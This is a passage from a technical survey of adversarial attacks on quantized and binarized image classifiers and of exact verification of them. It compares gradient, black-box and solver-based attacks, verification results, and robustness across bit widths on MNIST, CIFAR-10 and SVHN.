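| 3 bits | 88% | 11% | 38% | 0% | 76% |
| 2 bits | 87% | 6% | 32% | 0% | 83% |
| 1 bit | 79% | 66% | 64% | 16% | 56% |

SPSA fooled the two- to four-bit networks on every image. The fully binary network kept 66% accuracy under BIM but only 16% under SPSA with the same budget, so BIM had missed adversarial examples for at least 50% of the images.

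A transfer attack alone would not have revealed this. Examples from the full-precision network left the binary one at 64%, close to BIM's 66%, and a tester might have concluded from this agreement that both figures were about right.

On SVHN, the fully binary network kept 79% accuracy under BIM and 40% under SPSA. CW cut accuracy to 6%, but its largest change to a pixel value averaged about 0.1 per image, three times the budget of the other attacks. Its result therefore doesn't show whether a stronger attack within that budget would push accuracy below 40%. I suspect a longer attack would push it well below, since SPSA took only 100 steps.

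### Why ZOO failed

ZOO fooled the full-precision network on every image but had little effect on the low-bit networks. It lowered the 2-bit network's accuracy only from 87% on clean images to 83%. When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights, ZOO and SPSA both reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at every precision, so the rounded activations must have caused ZOO's failure on the low-bit networks.

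For each pixel value $i$, ZOO estimates the slope of its objective $g$ as

$$\frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ picks out that pixel value and $h$ is a small constant. Usually no activation changes bucket and the slope is zero, which is also how Rakin and colleagues explained ZOO's failure on their networks. Occasionally an activation does cross an edge, and the estimate explodes. If the objective jumps by 0.1 and $h$ is 0.001, the slope comes out as 50, although the objective is flat on both sides of the jump.

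SPSA also estimates the slope from the model's outputs, but it disturbs the input much more. Bernhard and colleagues moved every pixel value by 0.01 at once, which on a CIFAR-10 image is an $L_2$ distance of $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$. This is enough to push many activations across bucket edges, and averaging over many edges gives a usable slope.

They also found that ZOO's few successes on low-bit networks needed unusually small perturbations, with an average $L_2$ distance of 0.13 on the 2-bit network against 0.60 for CW. They suggest that where ZOO works, it estimates the true gradient better than the straight-through estimator does. A simpler explanation is that the 4% of images on which ZOO succeeds are probably those nearest the decision boundary, which need the smallest changes.

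### Transfer between precisions

Bernhard and colleagues describe transfer between precisions as poor, and it certainly was from the fully binary network. BIM examples made on that network left the full-precision network with 88% accuracy and the two- to four-bit networks with 79% to 86%, nearly their clean accuracy. But BIM worked badly on the binary network itself, so its examples had little adversarial effect to transfer.

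I would call transfer among the other networks moderate. Adversarial examples crafted on a full-precision network cut the accuracy of two- to four-bit networks from about 88% to between 26% and 38%.

Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations for why attacks transfer poorly between precisions. First, rounding can put the clean and the perturbed value into the same bucket, which cancels the attack. They call this the quantization shift phenomenon. Second, the gradients of different networks point in different directions, and they measured cosine similarities close to 0 between precisions. Both effects are plausible, but the experiment lacks a control. Two full-precision networks that start from different random weights also have different gradients, and testing transfer between them would show how much of the loss in attack success comes from precision.

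Bernhard and colleagues also built a defense that uses the differences between the networks. It runs the full-precision network and the four quantized ones on each image, and answers only if at least four of the five agree (all five on SVHN). It answered on 87% of clean images, and those answers were right 90% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 98% for SVHN.

SPSA examples made on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network still got past the defense on 59% of the images. On SVHN, where the networks had to be unanimous, only 20% did. The attacker did not target the other four networks. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defense is useless against someone who knows how the device implements its network.

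### Random search on binary networks

Square Attack does not estimate a slope at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it to search at random, using only the network's score for each class. It tries to lower the margin

$$L = f_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x),$$

where $f_y$ is the score of the correct class. A negative margin means that the network misclassifies the image.

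The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by the full budget $\epsilon$ in every colour. At each step it picks a randomly placed square and, for each colour, a random direction, then sets the values in the square to $\epsilon$ above or below the original. It keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on. A square covering 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, for example, is 7 pixels wide.

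Gupta and Ajanthan ran Square Attack on their CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8. The table compares Square Attack with ordinary PGD and with PGD after they rescaled the logits using the Jacobian rule.

| Network | PGD | Square Attack | PGD, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00% | 0.55% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57% | 21.45% | 0.03% |
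| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04% | 2.25% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 1.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 16.67% | 0.01% |

Square Attack did as well on networks with only their weights binarized as on the full-precision networks. It exposed the false robustness without any repair because it works on the logits, which a saturated softmax does not affect. An attacker who sees only probabilities might be less successful, because a probability that rounds to exactly 1 does not change when the image changes slightly.

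Binary activations made Square Attack much weaker. On the fully binary ResNet-18, it left 21.45% accuracy, more than plain PGD did. A tester who distrusted the gradients and relied on Square Attack would have reported about a fifth of the images as robust, although nearly all of them have adversarial examples within the budget.

### Why flat scores slow a search

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe Square Attack as unaffected by gradient masking because it uses no local gradient information. That holds when the masking comes from a saturated softmax or a badly chosen stand-in for rounding. But a step function can leave the margin exactly the same when the input changes, and Square Attack discards such changes because it keeps only those that strictly reduce the margin.

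Suppose a binary unit switches on when its input reaches 0, and its input is now −1. Four different square perturbations would each add 0.3, enough together to switch it on. If the activation were real-valued, each square would lower the margin a little and the attack would keep all four. Because the activation is binary, no square changes the output alone, so the attack discards each one and tries the next from −1.

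Complete flatness is probably rare in a large network, since changing a whole square of pixels usually flips at least one activation, but the scores are still coarse. If the last layer has weights of ±1 and takes activations of ±1, with no further scaling, flipping one activation changes the difference between two class scores by either 0 or 4. Ties will be common, and small improvements won't show up in the scores.

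More queries should help, and so might accepting ties as well as improvements, which would let the search move across flat regions. Andriushchenko and colleagues' convergence result for random search does not apply here because it assumes a smooth function.

Quantization might hinder label-only attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, less. The predicted label is a step function of the input for every network, so these attacks never depended on small changes in the scores. Neither Bernhard and colleagues nor Gupta and Ajanthan tried one.

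Gupta and Ajanthan tried the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image, like the Boundary Attack, but uses gradients to follow the boundary. It reduced accuracy to 0.81% on the fully binary ResNet-18 and 0.10% on the VGG-16, far lower than Square Attack did, though it took several hours. This suggests that starting on the wrong side of the boundary helps, but it's hard to tell how much because the attack also uses gradients.

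### Binary networks as integer programs

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, used the steps directly instead of smoothing them. Every unit in a binary network is either on or off, so they wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can search such a program for the best solution.

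The attacker chooses a perturbation $p$ of the image, with no element larger than $\epsilon$, to maximize the score of a target class minus the score of the class the network now predicts. For each unit $j$ in layer $l$, the program has a variable $a_{l,j}$ for its weighted input and a variable $h_{l,j}$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. One pair of inequalities ties them together:

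$$L_{l,j}\,(1 - h_{l,j}) \;\le\; a_{l,j} \;\le\; U_{l,j}\,h_{l,j}.$$

Here $L_{l,j}$ and $U_{l,j}$ are the lowest and highest values the input can take within the budget. Suppose they are −5 and 7. If $h$ is 1, the input must lie between 0 and 7, and if $h$ is 0, it must lie between −5 and 0. The remaining equations compute each layer's inputs from the layer before. If the solver finishes, it has found the best perturbation within the budget for that target class.

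The solver finished only on small problems. Khalil and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 units. At a budget of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, the solver took an average of 27 seconds per image on a network with two layers of 100 units, and 777 seconds on one with two layers of 200. At larger budgets, most runs hit the time limit of 1,800 seconds. The usual MNIST budget is 0.3.

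### Solving one layer at a time

Their faster method, IProp, starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards. A unit in that layer matters only if its weight to the target class differs from its weight to the predicted class. The attacker wants the unit on if its weight is +1 to the target class and −1 to the predicted class, and off if the signs are reversed. These choices give an ideal pattern of activations, but a small perturbation can rarely produce all of it.

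IProp therefore tries to change only a few units in a layer at a time. It keeps the units that already match the ideal pattern and adds a few random ones that don't, at first 5% of the layer's width. It then solves a small integer program to find activations in the layer below that would produce as many of these target values as possible. Among equally good solutions it chooses the one closest to the current activations, because that should be easier to reach. IProp repeats this down to the first layer, where it solves for a perturbation within the budget. It runs the perturbed image through the real network and keeps the perturbation if the target class's score has risen relative to the predicted class's. Each layer's problem is still NP-hard in theory, but the solver took only seconds.

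On 100 test images from each dataset, IProp came close to the full solver's success rate where the solver could finish, and it beat an iterated FGSM with straight-through gradients on nearly every network and budget. FGSM largely stopped improving after 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding better perturbations. A saturated softmax can't explain FGSM's shortfall, because Khalil and colleagues had it follow the difference between the two class scores. They attribute the shortfall to the smooth stand-in for the real network. When they varied one input to a small network with three layers of 30 units, its scores behaved very differently from the stand-in's.

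The gradients were not worthless, though. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second FGSM run often raised its success rate considerably.

Gupta and Ajanthan later compared IProp with PGD using rescaled logits on a binary MNIST network with five layers of 100 units. PGD changed the prediction more often than IProp did at every budget they tried. So a good gradient attack can outperform IProp even on the small networks it was built for.

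The full program is impractical for larger networks because it needs one on-off variable for each hidden unit. The networks of Khalil and colleagues had between 200 and 1,000 hidden units. A single convolutional layer with 128 filters that keeps the 32 × 32 size of a CIFAR-10 image has 131,072.

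## What exact verification finds

An exact verifier does not use gradients, so shattered gradients or a saturated softmax cannot affect its result. If it finishes on every test image, the share it proves safe is the exact robust accuracy, not just an upper bound. Such proofs are practical for binary networks because the most complicated operation in a binary unit is counting.

### A binary unit as a count

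Suppose a unit has five inputs and five weights, all −1 or +1, and no bias. An input multiplied by its weight gives +1 if the two agree and −1 if they don't. With $a$ agreements the sum is

$$a - (5 - a) = 2a - 5.$$

The unit outputs +1 when the sum is at least 0, which requires $a \ge 2.5$, or at least three agreements. A bias or batch normalization only moves this threshold. For example, if the sum had to reach 2, the unit would need $a \ge 3.5$, or at least four agreements. Rounding the threshold up doesn't change the output, because $a$ is always a whole number.

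Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translate these counts into a formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Let $l_i$ mean "input $i$ agrees with its weight". The solver cannot add, so they introduce helper variables. The variable $r_{i,j}$ is true if at least $j$ of the first $i$ statements are true:

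$$r_{i,j} \iff r_{i-1,j} \;\lor\; (l_i \land r_{i-1,j-1}).$$

Either there were already $j$ agreements before input $i$, or there were $j-1$ and input $i$ adds one. A unit with five inputs and a threshold of three needs 15 helper variables.

The complete formula requires every pixel to stay within the budget, each unit's output to match its count of agreeing inputs, and the predicted class to be wrong. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If our five-input unit has to be off and two inputs already agree with their weights, the other three must disagree. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it records the guesses responsible and rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Values that satisfy the formula describe an adversarial image. If the solver rules out every possibility, no such image exists within the budget. Khalil and colleagues express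 the same problem as an integer program.

### Binary MNIST networks with ordinary training

Narodytska and colleagues verified a network that turned each pixel black or white, then passed the image through one hidden layer of 200 units and three of 100. On average, the formula for one image had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. To speed up the search, they split the network after its first layer. One part of the search found activations that a permitted perturbation could produce, and the other checked whether the remaining layers would misclassify them. If not, the solver identified the activations that prevented misclassification and excluded every pattern that contained them.

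The solver had a limit of 300 seconds per image. The table covers 200 correctly classified digits from a harder version of MNIST that uses patches of black-and-white pictures as backgrounds. Perturbation budgets are on the 0–255 scale, and the last two columns are calculated by subtraction from the paper's counts.

| Budget | Proved safe | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
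| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 112 | 84 |

More than half of the images had adversarial examples at a budget of 5 out of 255, about a fifteenth of the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. One-bit weights and activations did not make this network robust. There was no full-precision network for comparison, so we can't tell whether they made it less robust.

### Convolutional networks built for verification

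Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, modified a SAT solver to keep a running count for each unit, which removes the need for helper variables. They also trained networks that are easy to verify. The small network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the large one has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. Activations are binary, but many weights are zero, so the weights are strictly ternary.

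The networks also round their inputs, in steps of 0.61 on MNIST's 0–1 scale and about 16 on CIFAR-10's 0–255 scale. Each step is slightly more than twice the largest perturbation budget tested, so an attacker can push a pixel value across at most one rounding boundary.

To choose the zeros, they tried the usual ternary threshold and a separate on-off mask that the network learns along with its weights. On small MNIST networks without adversarial training, both methods set a little over 80% of the weights to zero, but the solver took an average of 756 seconds per image with the threshold and 0.002 seconds with the mask. The times differ because the methods put the zeros in different places. The first convolutional layer had 16% zeros with the threshold and 91% with the mask.

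The networks also differed in robustness. On 40 test images with a budget of 0.1, the solver proved the masked network safe on 52% and the thresholded one on none, with 15% undecided. The masked network's robustness is real and was achieved without adversarial training. But low precision can't explain the difference, because both networks had binary activations, weights of −1, 0 and +1, and the same rounded inputs. The reason is more likely that the output of a 4×4 filter with 91% zeros depends on only one or two pixels, so an attacker has few small changes to combine. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2, neither kind of small network was safe on any of the 40 images.

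### How far PGD overestimates robustness

Exact results also let us measure gradient masking in percentage points. Jia and Rinard trained the large CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples with a budget of 8, using different stand-ins for the slope of the binary activation. "Hard tanh" is the straight-through estimator with a clamp at −1 and 1, while the slope of the plain tanh falls off gradually. In the tuned version, they adjusted the steepness of the tanh at the start of each epoch to make PGD as successful as possible. They used the same stand-in for PGD in testing as in training.

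| Stand-in slope | Clean images | PGD | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tanh | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Tuned tanh | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Tuned tanh, plus training on the solver's adversarial examples | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

With the hard tanh, about half of the images that survived PGD had an adversarial example that PGD missed. The tuned network's accuracy under PGD was only two points higher, but its verified robust accuracy was nearly twice as high. Training against a PGD attack with poor gradients therefore produced a less robust network, and testing with the same attack mostly hid the difference.

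The gap was much larger when the test budget exceeded the training budget. These are the results for two large MNIST networks, both tested with 100 steps of PGD:

| Test budget | Trained at 0.1: PGD | Trained at 0.1: proved safe | Trained at 0.3: PGD | Trained at 0.3: proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.47% | 91.68% | 94.82% | 93.71% |
| 0.2 | 92.56% | 75.35% | 92.19% | 88.55% |
| 0.3 | 86.98% | 40.14% | 87.90% | 77.59% |

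At a budget of 0.3, the two networks' accuracies under PGD differed by less than a point, but their true robust accuracies differ by 37 points. At 0.1, PGD ranked them in the wrong order. A stronger attack, perhaps with rescaled logits as in Gupta and Ajanthan's work, might have found more of the adversarial examples that PGD missed. The table supports both sides of the dispute to some extent. PGD overestimated the first network's robustness by 47 points, but the second network classifies more than three quarters of the images correctly under every permitted perturbation.

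Exact verification also applies to defenses that combine networks. Jia and Rinard paired their small and large MNIST networks and rejected any image on which the two disagreed. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker could fool the pair on 17.21% of the images, compared with 22.41% for the large network alone. The agreement rule adds only a few conditions to the solver's formula.

### Comparison with full-precision networks

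Jia and Rinard compared their binary networks with published results for full-precision networks with the same layer sizes. Xiao and colleagues had trained these full-precision networks to be easy to verify too. The "undecided" column gives the share of images on which the full-precision verifier ran out of time. The binary networks had no undecided images.

| Dataset and budget | Size | Binary: clean | Binary: proved safe | Full precision: clean | Full precision: proved safe | Full precision: undecided |
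|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 97.44% | 89.29% | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 97.46% | 91.68% | 98.95% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 94.31% | 66.42% | 97.33% | 80.68% | 1.02% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 96.36% | 77.59% | 97.54% | 59.6% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Small | 46.58% | 26.13% | 61.12% | 45.93% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Large | 47.35% | 30.49% | 61.41% | 41.4% | 9.6% |
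| CIFAR-10, 8 | Small | 37.75% | 18.93% | 40.45% | 20.27% | 2.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Large | 35.00% | 22.55% | 42.81% | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The binary network appears more robust in two rows, both for large networks at the larger budget, but in both the undecided images could reverse the order. On MNIST, for example, the full-precision network's robust accuracy lies somewhere between 59.6% and 83.7%, and the binary network's 77.59% falls inside that range. In the other six rows the binary network is less robust, by between 1 and 20 points. None of the eight comparisons shows that binarization adds robustness. The training methods also differed, and Xiao and colleagues tested their large networks on only 1,000 images, so small differences mean little.

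Binarization does speed up verification. At a budget of 8, verifying the large CIFAR-10 network took 0.18 seconds per image, compared with 422 seconds for the full-precision one. The proof is also more trustworthy, because counting involves no floating-point rounding. Verifiers for full-precision networks usually assume exact real arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard had earlier built adversarial examples for networks that such a verifier had certified as safe.

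Much of the speed comes from a training penalty that keeps the counting thresholds low. If a unit switches off once more than three of its inputs are on, the solver can determine the unit's output after finding four that are on. On the large MNIST network, the penalty cut the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Without the penalty, many images were still undecided after an hour. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy from 98.88% to 96.26% on MNIST and from 53.91% to 35.17% on CIFAR-10.

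### Robustness does not change steadily with bit width

When a network uses several bits, each unit multiplies and adds integers, then rounds and clamps the result, so a simple count no longer describes the unit. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) express these operations as logic on individual bits and pass the resulting formula to a bit-vector solver.

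Giacobbe and colleagues show that a network can be robust at one precision, vulnerable at the next and robust again at a third. This happens because rounding can move a value up at one precision and down at another. Rounding 5/16 to the nearest value with one, two and three fractional bits, with ties rounded up, gives 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8. If a network changes its answer at 0.3, the versions with one and three fractional bits give one answer and the version with two gives the other. Giacobbe and colleagues built a network with one input and four hidden units in which an attacker succeeds at two fractional bits but not at one or three. For a different input, the pattern is reversed. A proof that the 8-bit version of a network is robust therefore doesn't guarantee that the 6-bit version is, and a proof for the full-precision network doesn't guarantee that either version is.

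The example proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often. They also tested an MNIST classifier at 6 to 10 bits. Results for the real-valued network often led to wrong conclusions about the quantized versions, and gradient attacks designed for quantized networks missed adversarial examples. Both kinds of error became more common as the number of bits fell. Acceptable robustness needed more bits than clean accuracy suggested, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' results for 5-bit activations.

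### How large a network a solver can handle

Giacobbe and colleagues verified a classifier with 890 neurons, and finding an attack took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić made the method much faster in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020). Their most useful step calculates the range of values that each unit can take within the budget. For example, if a unit's input can never fall below zero, the solver can skip the negative case.

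They tested a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters and layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons. It was probably the same design, since the layers total 890 neurons if the 784 input pixels are counted. The table gives the share of images for which the solver found either a proof or an attack.

| Budget (0–255 scale) | MNIST, best earlier version | MNIST, improved | Fashion-MNIST, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
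| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 40.9% |

Even the improved solver failed on nearly half of the MNIST images at a budget of 4/255, about a nineteenth of the usual 0.3. Part of the difficulty is that rounding turns a ReLU's two straight pieces into a flat piece for every level, which makes the linear programming that works well on full-precision networks very inefficient.

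Henzinger and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason. Verifying full-precision networks is NP-complete, which roughly means that an attack may be hard to find but is easy to check once proposed. They proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder still. Unusually, the proof allows conditions on individual bits of the output and treats the bit width as part of the problem, written as an ordinary number. The seven digits "1000000" are enough to specify numbers a million bits long, and the proof relies on such enormous widths.

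Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that many people have misread this result, and that the extra difficulty comes from the richer language for conditions, not from quantization. They also prove that at a fixed precision, verification stays NP-complete even with conditions on individual bits. So the richer language alone can't explain the difficulty, and the hard cases seem to need a variable bit width as well. An ordinary robustness check on an 8-bit network involves neither, since the width is fixed and the check only tests whether another class can score higher.

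*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) verifies networks that mix binary and full-precision layers, such as partly binary ImageNet networks. *QVIP* (2022) uses integer linear programming to verify quantized networks, and *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) verifies binarized ones.

Solvers are still far from verifying the networks in the dispute over masking. Judging by its layer sizes, Jia and Rinard's large CIFAR-10 network has about 2.5 million weights, roughly 90% of them zero, and it classifies only 35% of clean images correctly when trained for a perturbation budget of 8. Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binary ResNet-18 reached 87.67% with ordinary training, but their rescaled attack had already broken it, so a proof would have added little. A proof would be much more useful for a large low-bit network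 that survives every known attack.

### Training for certificates

Interval bound propagation needs less computation than exact verification, but it is not exact. It replaces each pixel with the range of values it can take within the budget, then computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no adversarial example exists within the budget. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the method can handle it by rounding the two ends of each range. With a step of 1, the range from 0.4 to 1.7 becomes 0 to 2.

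The ranges are often too wide. If a unit subtracts one input from another and both lie between 2 and 3, the calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. But if the two inputs are always equal, the true result is always 0. The method can therefore fail to prove that a network is safe on an image even when it is, and networks usually have to be trained to keep the ranges narrow.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, do this with the rounding included. Training follows the gradient of the ranges instead of the ordinary outputs. They report that this method significantly outperforms earlier ones for training and certifying quantized networks. Training still needs an approximate derivative for the rounding. A poor approximation may produce a worse network, but it can't make the certificate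 wrong, because checking the ranges afterwards requires no gradient.

Randomized smoothing extends certificates to larger networks by changing how the system classifies. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class the network predicts most often. If one class wins by a wide margin, a small perturbation cannot change the outcome. The certificate holds with high probability, not certainty, because the system can only estimate the margin from a sample. Earlier proofs assumed continuous noise, which does not suit integer-only hardware. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) therefore uses discrete Gaussian noise, so a quantized network can run the whole procedure in integers.

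For ordinary continuous Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, if the network predicts the winning class with probability $p$, the certified $L_2$ distance is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on the 0–1 scale and $p = 0.9$, this gives 0.32. The usual budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 1.74. To certify that distance with the same noise, the network could predict another class on only about two noisy copies in a trillion.

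## What difference between precisions remains under strong attacks and equal training?

For networks too large to verify, the fairest comparison is to give every precision the same adversarial training and then attack each one as strongly as possible. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, binary weights lowered accuracy under attack by about 6 to 9 points, while 4 to 8 bits lowered it by at most 1 point when every network started from random weights. With ordinary training, accuracy under attack at this budget is near 0% at every precision, so there is no meaningful difference to measure.

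### Binary weights after adversarial training

Gupta and Ajanthan gave four ResNet-18s the same adversarial training, using PGD with seven steps of length 2. One had full-precision weights, and the other three had weights binarized by different methods. BinaryConnect rounds the weights at every training step, whereas MD-tanh-S and GD-tanh push real-valued weights gradually towards −1 and +1. All four kept full-precision activations. The last column gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with logits rescaled by the Hessian rule.

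| Weights | FGSM | PGD, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 62.38% | 48.54% |
| Binary, BinaryConnect | 53.91% | 39.34% |
| Binary, MD-tanh-S | 55.10% | 40.67% |
| Binary, GD-tanh | 56.13% | 42.30% |

Gradient masking probably doesn't explain much of the remaining difference. Rescaling the logits lowered the FGSM accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only one or two points, whereas it had let FGSM completely defeat the ordinarily trained binary networks. Adversarial training makes a network's predictions much less confident, so its softmax rarely saturates. The average error signal in a full-precision ResNet-18 was 0.23 with adversarial training and 0.009 without it.

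Gupta and Ajanthan also varied how far they rescaled the logits. At the setting where the attack was strongest, the full-precision network kept 47.66% accuracy, compared with 40.01% for the binary MD-tanh-S network and 41.97% for the binary GD-tanh network. Rescaling too far weakened the attack and left the full-precision network at 57.57%. But the binary networks trailed by 5 to 8 points at every setting, so the gap doesn't depend on the exact amount of rescaling.

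*An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Models with High Efficiency* (2020) compares the drop in clean accuracy with the drop in robust accuracy when the weights go from full precision to binary, which is a sensible way to test how much of the gap is lost capacity. If both drop by similar amounts, the binary network is simply a worse classifier, but if robust accuracy drops much further, binary weights make the network easier to fool.

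Gupta and Ajanthan don't report clean accuracies for their adversarially trained networks, so we can't apply the test directly. Their FGSM results are a weak substitute. The binary networks were already 6 to 9 points behind after a single gradient step, and a better-aimed 20-step attack barely widened the gap, as we would expect if most of it already existed on clean images. With ordinary training, binary weights lowered the MD-tanh-S network's clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. But Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs more capacity, so binary weights could lower clean accuracy more in that setting. This reading would be wrong if the adversarially trained binary networks matched the full-precision ones on clean images.

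Song and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks lost accuracy faster than others as the number of weight bits fell. On MNIST the gap widened with each reduction, and on CIFAR-10 all their networks degraded at one and two bits. They suggest that adversarial training produces more complicated decision boundaries, which presumably need more precise weights. But they rounded the weights only after training. The binary networks above were trained at binary precision and kept around 40% accuracy under attack, so a good part of the damage Song and colleagues measured must come from rounding after training.

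### A sweep from 32 bits to 4

Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* that earlier studies disagree because they quantized at different stages. Some rounded an ordinary network, some rounded an adversarially trained one, and some ran adversarial training and quantization together. The team tried the combinations on one small network, a ResNet-20, using CIFAR-10 and the same number of bits for weights and activations. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8.

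| Training | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rounding included from the start | 91.71 / 0.00 | 91.27 / 0.00 | 91.34 / 0.00 | 91.18 / 0.00 |
| Adversarial, rounded afterwards | 77.06 / 46.43 | 76.95 / 46.58 | 76.95 / 47.74 | 76.16 / 47.84 |
| Adversarial, then quantization-aware on clean images | 90.93 / 0.00 | 90.48 / 0.03 | 90.28 / 0.13 | 88.95 / 0.10 |
| Adversarial, rounding included from the start | 76.30 / 46.83 | 74.41 / 46.79 | 74.04 / 46.48 | 72.17 / 45.83 |
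| Ordinary, then adversarial with rounding | 70.65 / 41.25 | 67.23 / 36.89 | 67.51 / 37.14 | 64.95 / 50.29 |
| Adversarial, then adversarial with rounding | 77.46 / 46.34 | 77.41 / 47.36 | 77.62 / 47.57 | 76.18 / 48.48 |

The fourth row gives the best-controlled comparison, since each network starts from random weights and gets the same adversarial training. Going from 32 bits to 4 lowers accuracy by 4.1 points on clean images and 1.0 point under attack. Lin and colleagues' earlier ResNet-18 with 2-bit activations showed the same pattern, losing 4.5 points on clean images and 1.6 under attack.

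Clean accuracy falls further than robust accuracy, probably because the images a weaker network gets wrong are mostly near a decision boundary, where an attack would have succeeded anyway. Of every 100 images, the 32-bit network in the fourth row classifies about 76 correctly without an attack, but misclassifies 29 of these under PGD. If the 4-bit network's extra mistakes on clean images come mainly from those 29, its accuracy under attack hardly changes.

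By the capacity test, 4-bit networks are worse classifiers but no easier to fool. However, these figures come only from PGD, which missed more adversarial examples at low precision in earlier tests. A gain or loss of one or two points could come from a weaker attack or from chance variation between training runs.

Li and colleagues write that when they round an adversarially trained network, robustness falls as the number of bits decreases, but in the second row of their table it rises slightly, from 46.43% to 47.84%. The safest conclusion is that rounding to 4 bits after adversarial training barely changed robustness.

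In the third row, quantization-aware training on clean images erased the robustness of an adversarially trained network. The same happened at 32 bits, so the cause was the continued training on clean images rather than the rounding.

In the fifth row, the 4-bit network looks 13 points more robust than the 6-bit one despite lower clean accuracy. No other row shows a similar jump. An attack with repaired gradients would be a natural check before attributing the difference to low precision.

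None of the 2-bit networks converged under adversarial training, so this sweep gives no robust accuracy at the precision where lost capacity should matter most. Gupta and Ajanthan adversarially trained networks with binary weights, and Lin and colleagues did so with 2-bit activations. But the first kept activations in full precision, the second kept weights in full precision, and both used larger networks.

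Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, because generating PGD examples with seven steps adds seven backward passes to every ordinary one. Li and colleagues therefore tried robust transfer learning, in which a network learns from an already robust one without new adversarial examples. Using all the training data, this gave 76.71% clean accuracy and 47.87% under PGD at 32 bits, 76.41% and 48.50% at 6 bits, and 74.40% and 45.10% at 4 bits. Here, compared with the 32-bit network, the 4-bit network lost slightly more accuracy under attack (2.8 points) than on clean images (2.3). The accuracy lost at 4 bits thus depends a little on the training method, but it stays small.

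With only 1% of the data, the 6-bit network still reached 76.45% and 47.93%, while the 4-bit one dropped to 66.89% and 43.42%.

### Smaller budgets

Low precision seems to help ordinarily trained networks at very small budgets. Under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 1, Li and colleagues found that 2-bit activations raised accuracy by 33.47 points over full precision, and 2-bit weights raised it by 7.31. This fits Lin and colleagues' first-layer measurement, in which rounding activations shrank small perturbations.

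*Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023) extends the comparison to ImageNet and AutoAttack. It tests ResNet-18s trained with three quantization-aware methods, DoReFa, PACT and LSQ, and uses a worst-case score over several attacks. Most of the quantized networks matched the full-precision network's clean accuracy of 71.06%, but at 2 bits DoReFa reached 62.31%, LSQ 65.97%, and PACT failed to train. At small perturbation budgets, networks with fewer bits had higher worst-case robustness, and almost all the quantized networks beat the full-precision one. At medium and large budgets, every network scored 0.

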